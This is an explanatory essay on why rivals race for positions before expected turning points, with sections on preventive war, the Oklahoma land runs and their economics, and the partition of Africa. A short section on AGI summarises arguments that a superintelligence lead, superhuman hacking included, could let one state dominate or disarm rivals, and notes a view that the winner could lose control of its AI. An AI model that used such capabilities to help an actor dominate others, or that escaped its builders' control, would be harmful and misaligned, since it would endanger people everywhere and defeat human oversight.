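# Do rival actors race for positions when a decisive transition is near?

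## What counts as a race before a turning point

When people, firms or states expect something to become much harder to get, they sometimes hurry to get it first. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, a starting gun sounded at Fort Reno, in what is now Oklahoma, at noon on April 22, 1889, and about 50,000 people raced for parcels in a tract of 1.9 million acres. Each good parcel went to whoever reached it first. A government that expects a neighbouring state to have the stronger army in five years has no set starting time and no authority to grant it ownership of what it takes, and its forecast may be wrong. But it may also decide to take what it wants from its neighbour soon.

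The same terms apply to settlers and governments. A *position* is anything an actor holds that will matter later, such as territory, weapons, equipment, legal claims, market share or computing power. A *turning point* is an expected event after which positions become much harder to change or much more valuable to hold. The event has to be expected because nobody can hurry ahead of a surprise, even though a surprise may freeze holdings just as firmly. It doesn't have to happen, since people can also race towards an event that never comes.

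### Three kinds of turning point

A *cut-off rule* recognises whatever each party holds on a given date. If a treaty lets each navy keep the ships it has on the day of signature, navies have a reason to finish ships before then, because any finished later must be scrapped. The land run was similar, since each parcel went to whoever staked it first and so had, in effect, its own cut-off. The people who write such rules can remove the reason to hurry by counting holdings as they stood a year before anyone announced the rule.

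The *end of fighting* can have a similar effect without any rule. Armies stop roughly where they stand, and the line between them remains because restarting the war would be too damaging or because outside powers guard it. The parties usually bargain over the end date too, so a side that is still gaining ground has a reason to prolong the talks.

A *power shift* is an expected change in the parties' relative ability to win a conflict. It need not lock their positions in place. The danger comes from what the stronger party will be able to demand afterwards. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon traces this danger to a *commitment problem*, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now not to exploit that strength. On his account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later,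 not because it expects an invasion. In 1914, for instance, German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans even if it never marched on Vienna. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint there, but no one could have held them to it once their army had grown.

Power shifts differ from other turning points in who wants to hurry. Before a cut-off date or a ceasefire, both sides want to hold more when it arrives. Before a power shift, the declining side has a reason to rush, while the rising side does best to wait. Levy's *Preventive War*, a short survey of the research, asks why Russian leaders confronted Germany in 1914 instead of buying time until their army was ready. Levy leaves the question open but suggests that the two governments may have misread the shift, measured different aspects of it, or focused mostly on domestic politics. An expected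 power shift therefore gives one side a motive to hurry, but a race between the two requires something more. Fear of being attacked while still weak could be enough, because it gives a rising state reason to arm faster and shorten the period of danger. Levy notes that German leaders had this fear before the First World War because they remembered Britain's seizure of the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807.

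### Grabbing, building and striking

A party that sees a turning point coming can grab things that are unowned or weakly held, build up its own stock, or strike its rival. Writers on the subject tend to call all three "racing", which hides some large differences between them.

Grabbing changes who holds what. When a rival has a claim to what is taken, the grab is a *fait accompli*, a limited gain seized at once, which the rival must then either accept or fight to reverse. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard recent example. In Fearon's model of such a grab, the whole prize is worth 1, *p* is the chance that state A would win a war over it, and *c* is the damage a war would do to state B, measured on the same scale. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c* from fighting, so it will accept any seizure that leaves it at least that much. If A knows *p* and *c*, it therefore takes *p* + *c* and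 avoids war. For example, if the odds are even and a war would do B damage worth a tenth of the prize, A can take six tenths without a war.

In practice A has to guess at *c*. A larger grab is worth more if B gives way but is more likely to start a war if B does not, and Fearon shows that under broad conditions A's best choice still carries some risk of war. The historical record looks similar. *By fait accompli, not coercion*, a research note on territorial gains, counts 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Dan Altman has since compiled data on 175 conquest attempts up to 2024. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College summarizes his finding that challengers since 1945 have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid war. Many of the wars since 1945 began when one of these challengers misjudged.

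Building adds to an actor's own strength without taking anything from others. Levy lists arms, alliances and economic revival among the ways a declining state can try to hold its place without fighting. Building is the hardest response for outsiders to interpret, because navies order ships and companies buy equipment in ordinary years too.

Striking aims at what the rival has or will soon have, and the striker may end up holding nothing new at all. Israel gained no territory when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Force or sabotage of this sort, used to stop a rival becoming stronger later, is *preventive action*. Levy separates it from preemption, where a state expects an attack at any moment and wants the advantage of the first blow. (Economists use the phrase *preemption game* for something wider, and often quite peaceful: a contest in which each party would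 rather move later but moves early to stop a rival moving first.)

The main reason to distinguish the three responses is that a state can substitute one for another. After Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, Israeli leaders sought weapons but could not get them from France or the United States. In Levy's account, that failure strengthened the case for attacking. An observer who counted only arms purchases would have seen Israel doing little about the shift while its motive for war was growing.

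### Telling a race from a coincidence

Many things happen shortly before a turning point without happening because of it. To call something a race, one needs to know whether the parties expected the turning point, whether they sped up because of it, and whether they would have acted anyway.

The best evidence that the parties expected a turning point is a document written before they acted, since memoir writers tend to credit themselves with foresight after the fact. Evidence that they sped up includes a date brought forward, a plan cut short, or an order doubled. It is hardest to establish what they would otherwise have done, which usually requires comparison with an older plan or with a similar party that did not see the turning point coming.

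Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a mixed case. Levy reports that Japanese leaders feared the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur, so they clearly expected a power shift. Timing also weighed on the decision to attack. Fearon recounts that at the imperial council of 4 February the chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately, though the navy asked for two more weeks. Yet most historians who have studied the case closely think the Japanese government would have settled for a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russian ministers refused one because they did not believe Japan would dare to fight. The expected shift explains Japan's hurry fairly well, but it does not by itself explain why the two countries went to war.

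Levy would reserve the label "preventive war" for a war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause, and he can think of no such war. He prefers to treat the motive as one cause among several. The same caution applies to races of every kind. Often a party would have acted anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. In that case, the race is only the difference, such as the extra ships or the two years gained.

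### Why the quiet cases matter

Famous scrambles are a poor sample because people remember them for the scramble. A list of them can't show how often a turning point approached and everyone stayed calm. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Suppose Taylor was right and, to use invented numbers, those powers went through forty power shifts and fought over five. Every war would have started in a power shift, but thirty-five of the forty shifts would have passed without a war. Data on land grabs and conquest attempts have the same gap. They can show how attempted seizures turn out, but not how many tempting chances states let pass.

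Cases of restraint are easy to find. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting nuclear weapons. MacDonald and Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) uses a better method, because it selects cases by decline rather than by war. It compares eighteen episodes since 1870 in which a great power lost ground sharply, and finds that the declining power frequently cut back its commitments and that this often worked. It also finds that the rate of decline explains how far states pull back and in what form. This is in slight tension with Levy's suggestion that a fast shift makes a military response more likely because it leaves less time to find allies or rearm. Perhaps a fast decline forces a state to choose between pulling back and fighting, but doesn't determine which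 it chooses.

However, inaction counts as restraint only if leaders saw the turning point coming and could have acted on it. Cases in which a government never noticed the turning point, or had no means of acting on it, are not informative.

### What might make the difference

Five conditions seem likely to separate the scrambles from the quiet cases.

One mark of such a race is a visible date. The completion of a railway or the delivery of an arms shipment gives a rival an obvious time to act, which gradual decline does not. In 1914, German generals thought they could beat Russia for years to come if it fought alone, but that after 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

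Gains also have to last. Levy points out that a strike on a facility which the rival can rebuild in a few years may not be worth the risk, and he credits Britain's patience with Germany in the mid-1930s largely to a belief that the German lead would be temporary. (Another explanation, which Levy thinks needs more testing, is that British leaders feared a preventive war would leave behind an order that nobody thought legitimate.)

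The third condition, which follows from the model of the grab, is that the position is easy to seize and hard for the rival to take back. Unowned land and thinly guarded islands fit both parts well.

Another case is a rival that can move first. Fearon models this for war. Let *f* be side A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if it has to defend. Once *f* − *s* exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no division of the prize makes both prefer peace. He doubts that this has often caused a war on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons a year earlier. More plausibly, a first-mover advantage narrows the range of possible settlements and makes other quarrels more dangerous. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that one mechanism underlies preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes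 over things that will affect future bargaining power.

The last condition is that the parties have not agreed on who gets what. If they have, they have less reason to race. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain something too, which weakened their motive to attack it. But the agreement has to hold after the turning point, and the Balkan example shows how easily one side can foresee that it will not.

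### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the term in 2014. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that the advantage is relative to what everyone else has at the time, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

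*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage to whoever gets there first the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows, and the leader then uses its better AI to develop weapons and disarm everyone else with little harm to itself. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the case most forcefully. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological edge of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks that in a very rapid takeoff a lead of months could be decisive. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the coalition already had its weapons and crews trained to use them,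 while a lead in research would still have to be turned into working weapons. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but replies that robot factories would shorten the wait and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy before any factory was needed.

Many people reject the conclusion that AI will give one state a decisive advantage. Those whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without producing a weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept most of the forecast about AI's power but think the winner would lose control of what it had built, so no state would hold the advantage. Still, two governments that both believe a short lead will be decisive have a motive to race, whether or not they are right. The essay *Will competition over advanced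 AI lead to war* argues from Fearon's commitment problem that they might even fight before either gains that advantage.

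## The Oklahoma land run of 1889 and the economics of claiming first

In the simplest race, whoever arrives first wins the whole prize. The Oklahoma land runs came close to this, and economists have used them to study how much of a prize's value people can waste by competing for it.

### The run of April 22, 1889

The land lay in the middle of Indian Territory, where the United States had resettled Native nations from the East since the 1830s. After the Civil War, in which some of these nations had sided with the Confederacy, the federal government made the Muscogee (Creek) and Seminole nations cede a large area. It moved other tribes onto much of this land but left empty a central block that became known as the Unassigned Lands. White settlers known as Boomers argued that the block was public land and that any settler could therefore claim 160 acres of it under the Homestead Act of 1862.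 Their best-known leader, David Payne, took several parties in, and the army marched them out. Railway companies wanted farmers along their lines, and the Frisco Railway bought 5,000 shares in Payne's colony, according to Turner's *Order and Disorder* (1993).

Congress eventually gave way, and President Benjamin Harrison proclaimed the opening. Anyone who entered and occupied the land before noon on opening day would lose the right to claim any of it. After that, a settler who reached a free plot could stake up to 160 acres, file a claim at the land office, and normally receive title after living on and farming the land for five years. There was room for at most 11,800 such farms, so if 50,000 people really lined up, there were about four people for every farm. Some of them wanted town plots instead and came by train. Guthrie and Oklahoma City had at least 10,000 settlers by sunset, according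 to the U.S. Census Bureau.

Federal land-grant records suggest that far fewer people raced for farms than popular accounts claim. Newspapers reported mostly from Guthrie and Oklahoma City, where the crowding was worst. At the Cheyenne and Arapaho opening in 1892, about four fifths of the land went unclaimed. Settlers competed for the good plots, and plenty of bad land was often left over.

The people who slipped in early became known as Sooners. Some contemporaries thought they made up half of the successful claimants in 1889, which Turner considers an exaggeration. Others were inside the boundary lawfully, and many of the special deputy marshals hired to keep order used the job to get land for themselves. In *Smith v. Townsend* (1893), the Supreme Court ruled against the claim of a railway worker who had waited on the company's right of way until noon and then staked the land beside it.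 The Court reasoned that anyone inside the boundary at noon had the head start that Congress had meant to prevent.

### The Cherokee Outlet, 1893

The losses from racing are easier to see in the largest run, on September 16, 1893. It opened the Cherokee Outlet, about 6 million acres that an 1835 treaty had granted to the Cherokee Nation. The Cherokees were leasing the land to cattlemen, who agreed in 1889 to pay $200,000 a year and had also offered to buy it for $3 an acre. Congress authorised an offer of $1.25 an acre. When the Cherokees refused, the secretary of the interior claimed that they had never held clear title, and Harrison banned grazing in the Outlet, ending the lease income. They sold the following year. Calamaio (2023), in *Doing a Land Office Business!*, puts the price at $8.5 million, less than half the cattlemen's offer.

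One race for land began before the run. The terms of sale allowed individual Cherokees to claim plots in the Outlet, and at least 140 applied. Some families already lived there, but most applications were part of efforts to acquire future townsites and railway depots. The Interior Department defeated these efforts by redrawing the townsites.

Meanwhile, more than 2,000 families of homeseekers had gathered on the border in southern Kansas by the end of 1892, many of them in tents. Turner describes people who had spent what they had on the journey, could find no work, and were often close to starvation. They waited about nine more months. The income they could have earned elsewhere was a cost of the race, just like the price of a fast horse.

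To keep out Sooners, the secretary of the interior, Hoke Smith, required every claimant to get a certificate from one of nine booths. The booths opened five days before the run, with 45 clerks working ten hours a day. About 115,000 people got certificates, which left a clerk roughly 70 seconds to establish each person's identity, take a sworn statement and write the certificate. Many people bought, stole or forged certificates instead. People could also get one honestly and then hide in the Outlet until noon. Smith also barred anyone who had been in the Outlet before, but he didn't say whether this included people who had once crossed it or worked there, and the lawsuits continued after the run.

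Estimates of how many people took part vary widely. Calamaio gives more than 150,000, while Moser's *The Cost of Free Land*, an account of the run from the Cherokee side, gives more than 100,000. Both put the number of plots at 42,000, so there were between two and four people per plot. Many of the winners sold their plots within weeks.

Officials kept using runs despite all this because they disliked the alternatives. Competitive bidding would have shut out most of the landless. A lottery would have given an equal chance to casual speculators, who might enter a draw but would probably not camp for months and race a wagon across the prairie. The hardship of the run was supposed to select people who intended to farm, but the quick sales suggest that it didn't do this very well.

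### A lottery and a sealed-bid sale

Congress and the Interior Department later changed the rule. Maguire and Wiederholt (2018), in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*, count four more runs after the first, followed by a lottery and a sealed-bid auction. By 1901 hardly any farmland was left to claim in the areas already opened. HistoryNet reports that only 32 acres in Lincoln County were vacant out of 1,163,000 in the Guthrie land district. Secretary of the Interior Ethan Allen Hitchcock wanted to end what he called "the old method of wild scramble". For the 1901 opening, settlers registered at El Reno or Fort Sill in July, and officials drew names.

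A fast horse or a hiding place in the grass is useless in a lottery, but a lottery can still be wasteful because people spend time and money to enter. Suppose a plot is worth 500 to the winner and registering costs 10 in fares and lost wages. If people keep registering for as long as the odds justify the trip, 50 will register for each plot and together spend 500, the plot's full value. If only 20 people per plot are eligible and live near enough to bother, they will spend 200, leaving a net gain of 300. A lottery therefore saves most when entry is cheap and the number of entrants is limited.

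In 1906 the government used sealed bids to sell the Big Pasture, grazing land it had held back for the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache. A bidder may pay as much for a plot as a racer would spend on getting it, but the seller receives the bidder's money, while no one else gains from the months a racer's family spends in a tent. The drawback, which officials had seen earlier, is that people without money can't bid.

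### Why racers come too early

The runs all had a starting time, but most frontiers had none, so settlers could get ahead of one another by coming years earlier. Yoram Barzel explained the logic in a 1968 article about inventions. An invention is worth more as its market grows, so it is often more profitable to wait before investing in it. But if the first inventor takes the whole market, anyone who waits for the best moment will lose to someone who doesn't, so somebody invents as soon as the invention would break even. Terry Anderson and Peter Hill applied the argument to the American frontier in 1990. Settlers who had to occupy land to own it came too soon, while someone who could buy it outright could leave it empty until it was worth farming. The same reasoning applies to anything the first claimant can keep, including satellite filings.

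An example shows how large the loss can be. Let *K* be the cost of settling a plot, *r* the interest rate, *x* the annual rent that the land would yield, and *g* the rate at which that rent grows. Here *K* is 1,000, *r* is 5% and *g* is 3%. A rent that starts at *x* and grows at *g* for ever is worth *x*/(*r* − *g*) today, so someone who settles when the rent is *x* gains

*x*/(*r* − *g*) − *K*.

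A secure owner can choose when to settle. Waiting another year means giving up that year's rent, *x*, but it saves a year's interest on the cost of settling, *rK*. The owner therefore waits as long as *x* is below *rK* and settles when

*x* = *rK* = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

At that point the land is worth 50/0.02 = 2,500, and the owner gains 1,500.

Racers can't wait that long. If one of them plans to settle when the rent reaches 50, another will come at 49, and a third at 48. This continues until settling earlier would lose money, which happens when

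*x*/(*r* − *g*) = *K*, or *x* = (*r* − *g*)*K* = 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

Then the land is worth 20/0.02 = 1,000, the same as the cost of settling it, and the winner gains nothing. Rent growing at 3% takes ln(50/20)/0.03, or about 30 years, to rise from 20 to 50, so the racers settle the land about 30 years too early.

The owner's gain of 1,500 lies 30 years in the future. Discounted back to the day the racers arrive, it is worth about 326, and the race destroys this value. Economists call the loss of a prize's value through the cost and haste of competing for it *rent dissipation*. The loss arises because the winner has put 1,000 into a plot that yields 20 in the first year, when the same sum would earn 50 in interest. The shortfall of 30 shrinks to nothing over the next three decades, and the discounted shortfalls also add up to 326.

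The waste depends on how fast the rent grows. If the rent were constant (*g* = 0), both the owner and the racers would settle at a rent of 50. At 4% growth, the racers would settle at 10, about 40 years before the owner. People therefore race earliest for things that are worth little now but that everyone expects to be worth a lot later.

Something similar still happens in tropical forests. In *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers*, Meyfroidt, Abeygunawardane and colleagues (2024) list people's anticipation of future gains among the main reasons new frontiers open. They also report that at least a third of agriculture-driven deforestation in the tropics is followed by no recorded farming on the cleared land. The causes include speculation and unclear ownership, but also mismanagement and violent conflict, so the figure is not a measure of racing.

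In Oklahoma the government kept the land closed until many people wanted to farm it at once, which probably removed much of the loss from settling too early. Some of that loss remained. In the Outlet, a quarter of those who held claims in 1894 had gone by 1897, after years of drought. Settlers also still competed on speed. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) adapted Barzel's model to this case and tested it on more than 73,000 homestead claims from five runs and one lottery. They found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. We would expect this if settlers were spending the value of the land on getting there first, but it doesn't show how much of that value they spent.

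In *The Costs of Free Land*, Bohanon and Coelho (1998) modeled both land rushes and lotteries and compared the model with evidence from the Oklahoma openings. They concluded that participants lost "some, if not all" of what they stood to gain from free land, which is a wide range, and that the real costs of a run differed from those of a lottery.

### When a race wastes less

In many races, unlike the example above, the losers get something. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied such a case in 1985, in what has become the standard *preemption game*. Two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt takes business from the other, which adopts later and still makes some profit. Each firm would like to wait for the best moment to go first, but knows that the other might go slightly earlier. The first adoption therefore happens earlier and earlier, until going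 first is worth exactly as much as going second, which economists call rent equalisation. The leader loses its advantage over the follower but need not lose all its profit, because it would rather come second than adopt at a loss.

They also found that if the advantage of going first is small enough, both firms may adopt late, and neither has a reason to move sooner. The equalisation result holds for two firms but not always for more. Models of a race to deploy AGI build on the same game.

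Arriving early brought a fairly small advantage in the Cheyenne and Arapaho opening of 1892. So much land was left over that latecomers could still get a farm, so settlers who arrived early could only get a better one. Turner says Sooners were less prominent there because good land was scarce and fewer people competed, although they still took a fair amount of the best land.

A race also wastes less when the racers' costs differ. Dean Lueck made this point in a 1995 article on the legal rule of first possession, under which the first person to take hold of something owns it. The claimant with the lowest costs only has to beat the next best, and gains from the difference in their costs. Suppose, in the earlier example, one settler lives nearby and can settle for 800, while everyone else still needs 1,000. The others won't come until the rent reaches 20, so the neighbour can settle just before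 that, when the land is worth about 1,000, and gain about 200. With secure ownership, the neighbour would have waited until the rent reached 40 and gained about 378, discounted back to the same day, so the race still leaves the neighbour a little over half of that gain.

If the neighbour can settle the land at a cost of 400, the threat of a race wastes nothing. Even without rivals, the neighbour would do best to settle when the rent reaches 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is also when the others would start to arrive.

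Settlers in Oklahoma differed in their horses, their knowledge of the land and how far they had to travel, which is a reason to doubt that racing used up the full value of the land. But the race itself produced some of these differences. A family that sold its farm to buy faster horses made the run easier by spending money beforehand, and that spending should be counted among the losses.

### Did homesteading buy anything?

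Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that early settlement, treated above as pure waste, benefited the government. The United States claimed far more land than it could cheaply defend against Native nations and foreign rivals. Settlers who rushed in to get free farms also held the territory, and they cost less than an army. If Allen is right, the losses from settling early were part of the cost of defence and should be compared with what forts and soldiers would have cost.

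In their book *Why the Rush?*, Allen and Leonard (2026) argue that the Homestead Act established American sovereignty in particular areas without military force by rushing millions of people into them, and that it helped the government defeat both military and legal challenges. If fewer people raced than popular accounts claim, the losses from racing were smaller too.

The defence argument gives a government a good reason to want people on the land early, but it is less clearly a reason to hold a race. A lottery whose winners have to live on their plots fills the land just as quickly, and the government ran one in Oklahoma in 1901. The argument does count against selling the land, the method that looks best in the settlement example, because buyers may leave it empty.

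The argument also fits Oklahoma less well than the earlier frontier. By 1889 no foreign power threatened the territory, and for most of the 1880s the army's job in both the Unassigned Lands and the Outlet was to keep settlers out. The legal part of the argument fits better. The Cherokees had a treaty claim to the Outlet, but once tens of thousands of families had farms there, no court or Congress was likely to give it back. By then, however, the government had used the grazing ban to push the Cherokees into selling.

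### When enclosure turns into a race

The settlement example assumes that the land is empty until someone claims it. In *A Model of Enclosures*, Baker and Conning (2025) instead assume that people already work the land in common and that outsiders can enclose plots, taking exclusive ownership of them at a cost. They ask whether one person's enclosure makes the next person more or less eager to enclose.

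Whether one enclosure encourages the next depends on what happens to the workers. On open land, they keep everything they produce, including the part that would otherwise go to a landlord as rent. An owner has to match those earnings to attract them, so unless enclosure makes the land much more productive, the owner hires fewer people than worked the plot before. The rest crowd onto the remaining open land, which lowers earnings there and therefore the wages owners have to pay. Lower wages make enclosed land more profitable, which strengthens the incentive to enclose the next plot. The effect reverses if enclosure multiplies the land's productivity by more than 1/*α*, where *α* is labour's share of output. Owners then hire more people than worked the land before, wages rise and the next encloser gains less. If labour's share is two thirds, this happens when enclosure makes the land more than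 one and a half times as productive.

Below that line, a race can start suddenly. Suppose enclosure adds nothing to output and labour's share is two thirds. If a plot would earn a rent of 90 once all the land was enclosed, the first plot enclosed would earn only 40 in the model. If enclosing a plot costs 60, no one will enclose alone, but everyone will if they expect everyone else to. To settle which happens, Baker and Conning assume that each claimant is slightly unsure how productive enclosed land will be and treats every possible level of enclosure by others as equally likely. The average rent across those levels is about 57. So nobody encloses at a cost of 60, but everybody does at a cost of 55, each spending 55 on fences and enforcement without raising output. The race can start even when enclosure makes the land less productive.

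In the model, a secure owner also doesn't always avoid the waste. A single company with the right to enclose all the land would do so at a cost of 60, or any cost below 90, because it doesn't have to guess what others will do. It would take most of its profit from the workers. The secure owner in the settlement example avoids this harm only because nobody is on the land to lose anything.

Making claimants pay the people they displace removes the profit from wasteful enclosure. In the model, though, full compensation can also prevent useful enclosure if access to the common land remains uncontrolled. Baker and Conning think the Homestead Act sometimes set off wasteful races and premature settlement. They point out that American policy protected early settlers' claims fairly well, while the compensation due to displaced Native Americans was effectively zero. Their model doesn't include timing,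 so it can't predict how early settlers would come, but it suggests that fewer would have come if they had needed to buy out the people already there.

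## The partition of Africa, 1880–1900

The European governments that divided Africa were also claiming land where other people already lived. In the 1880s and 1890s, Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy and King Leopold II of Belgium claimed nearly the whole continent in what became known as the *Scramble for Africa*. No central authority set a starting time or registered their claims. A claim counted only if the other claimants accepted it, and they mostly did so without fighting.

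### How much changed hands

Boahen (2021), in *L’Afrique Face au Défi Colonial*, estimates that African kings, queens and chiefs still governed about 80% of the continent in 1880. Macmillan's *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914* puts the European share at barely 20% in 1880 and over 90% by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. Macmillan's *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880* puts the initial share at 10%. This is close to the geographer Alexander Supan's figures. His 1906 table, reproduced in INCOIS's *Colonial expansion 1876*, shows 10.8% of Africa under colonial rule in 1876 and 90.4% in 1900. Portuguese claims may explain part of the gap between the 10% and 20% estimates. Portugal held ports in Angola and Mozambique but claimed much more, and those two countries now cover about 7% of Africa.

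European powers claimed most of Africa's interior after 1887. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) used historical maps to measure formal European claims. In 1887 the powers claimed 56% of the land within 300 km of the sea but only 22% of the land farther inland, and much of that was Leopold's Congo. By 1895 they claimed 83% of the coastal belt and 58% of the interior, and by 1902 their share of the interior had reached 90%.

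These figures all measure shares of territory claimed on a map, and a power often claimed a region years before it governed anyone there. John Scott Keltie, whose 1893 history MacKenzie discusses, already counted more than 10 million square miles under European rule. That is about 85% of Africa, which makes sense only if he included regions that Europeans had divided among themselves but not yet reached.

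### From the Congo to Fashoda

UNESCO's *General History of Africa VII* (1990) traces the start of the partition to 1876, when Leopold held a geographical conference in Brussels. The association he founded there hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley in 1879 to work on the Congo. Portugal, offended by a late invitation, sent out its own expeditions. In September 1880 Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, an explorer in French service, obtained a treaty from Makoko, the ruler of the Bateke, which gave France a claim on the north bank of the Congo. An explorer's treaty did not bind a government until the government ratified it, which took France two years.

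Meanwhile, Britain occupied Egypt. The Egyptian government owed large sums to European investors, and Britain and France had jointly supervised its finances since 1879. When a movement led by army officers threatened this arrangement, Britain invaded alone in the summer of 1882 and stayed. France lost its share of control over Egypt's finances, and that November the French parliament ratified Brazza's treaty with hardly any opposition.

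Historians disagree about which of these events set off the rest. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), start with Britain's occupation of Egypt in 1882. UNESCO's account rejects this because Leopold, Portugal and France were all expanding before then. They were, but the account also lists the ratification of Brazza's treaty as a sign of France's expansionist mood in 1879 and 1880. The vote to ratify it came about two months after British troops entered Cairo, so the occupation probably did help to turn the explorer's treaty into French policy.

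Leopold, France and Portugal now all had claims near the mouth of the Congo. In February 1884 Britain signed a treaty recognising Portugal's claim in return for low tariffs, but the other powers objected and Britain dropped it. In April Leopold promised France the first right to buy his territory if he ever had to give it up. This gave the other powers a reason to want him to succeed, since France stood to gain the Congo if he failed.

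Germany entered the partition the same year, claiming South-West Africa, Togo and Cameroon. The British consul, Edward Hewett, was on his way to Cameroon to sign treaties of his own, but he arrived five days after the German envoy, Gustav Nachtigal, had raised the flag there.

The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, then hosted a conference on the Congo in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, 14 states took part. Over the next decade the powers moved inland, and between 1889 and 1894 they divided most of the interior outside the Sahara by treaty.

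The last major confrontation came on the upper Nile, which France hoped to reach to reopen the question of Egypt. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand landed on the Atlantic coast in 1896 and reached Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, in July 1898 with about 130 soldiers. In September General Herbert Kitchener arrived from the north with 1,500. The two commanders left the dispute to their governments. France ordered Marchand to withdraw in November, and an agreement in March 1899 kept France out of the Nile valley.

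### What the Berlin Act required

The Berlin conference drew a rough outline around only one territory, the Congo Free State, contrary to the common belief that it carved up Africa. The powers later revised most of that outline. The conference dealt mainly with trade and with shipping on the Congo and the Niger. Its rules on new claims take up two short articles near the end of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*.

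Article 34 requires any power that takes new land on the African coast, or declares a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they can make their own claims. Article 35 obliges the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupy to protect existing rights and, where agreed, freedom of trade and transit. This became known as *effective occupation*, the principle that a power must set up some working government, as well as raise a flag, to support its claim.

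Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 applies to the interior, where most of the later claims lay. Article 34 mentions protectorates but Article 35 does not, so a power could declare a protectorate, give notice, and argue that it had no duty to administer the territory.

The rush began before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused it. The Act also set no date on which holdings would freeze, so it was not a cut-off rule. It may still have sped up the rush, and UNESCO reports that news of the conference made the Scramble more intense. Britain's treaties with African rulers are loosely consistent with this. Paine and colleagues count an average of 0.9 a year from 1808 to 1883 and 59 a year from 1884 to 1893. But the later figure is a ten-year average, so it can't show whether the jump began before or after the delegates met, and Hewett was already collecting treaties in the summer of 1884.

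UNESCO thinks effective occupation made the conquest bloodier, because powers sent armies to make good their claims. But Paine and colleagues find that treaties with local rulers usually served as proof of a claim even when no administration followed. France got a treaty from Futa Jalon, a state in present-day Guinea, in 1881, and Portugal later recognised the French protectorate there. France did not defeat Futa Jalon until 1896, so for fifteen years its claim rested mostly on written agreements. Soldiers mattered more where two powers held conflicting treaties. French troops occupied Bussa, on the Niger, during one such dispute, and Britain and France almost went to war over it in 1898.

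### Claims made to keep others out

A *preclusive claim* is one that a power makes mainly to stop a rival from getting the land. Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, gave the idea its best-known phrase in March 1893, when he said in a speech that Britain was "pegging out claims for the future". He argued that the world was not elastic, so the country had to think about what it would want later. The inventors in Barzel's model also hurry to stop a rival from getting there first.

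French tariffs made waiting look riskier for Britain. Britain had been content with informal influence over much of the African coast, since its merchants could trade there without the government paying for a colony. If France annexed a port, it might charge British goods higher duties than French ones. In June 1883 Percy Anderson of the Foreign Office wrote that British protectorates on the West African coast would be unwelcome but French ones would be fatal. The historian Carlton Hayes, whom UNESCO quotes, argued that Britain took so much land partly to stop protectionist powers from monopolising it.

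The best evidence that Britain wanted territory in order to keep rivals out is that it was willing to let others have some of it. In the 1890s, Britain leased land along the Nile to the Congo Free State and supported Italy's early claims to Ethiopia. According to Paine and colleagues, it did both mainly to create buffers against France. If Britain had wanted the Nile land for its crops or minerals, it would hardly have leased it to the Congo Free State.

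Tariffs explain the partition of East Africa less well. The Berlin Act's free-trade zone stretched from the Congo basin to the Indian Ocean and included Uganda and most of what are now Kenya and Tanzania. The signatories had promised to treat all nations' goods alike there, but Britain and Germany still divided the region in 1886 and 1890. Rosebery gave his speech while trying to persuade a reluctant cabinet to keep Uganda.

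Robinson and Gallagher attribute this to strategy. Britain wanted to control Egypt because the Suez Canal was its short route to India. Egypt depended on the Nile, so Britain also wanted the upper Nile, and then Uganda, near the river's source. Each claim protected an earlier one. This is still preclusion, but it protects a sea route instead of a market. The explanation fits the Nile well, but according to UNESCO, historians who tested it in other parts of Africa found it inadequate.

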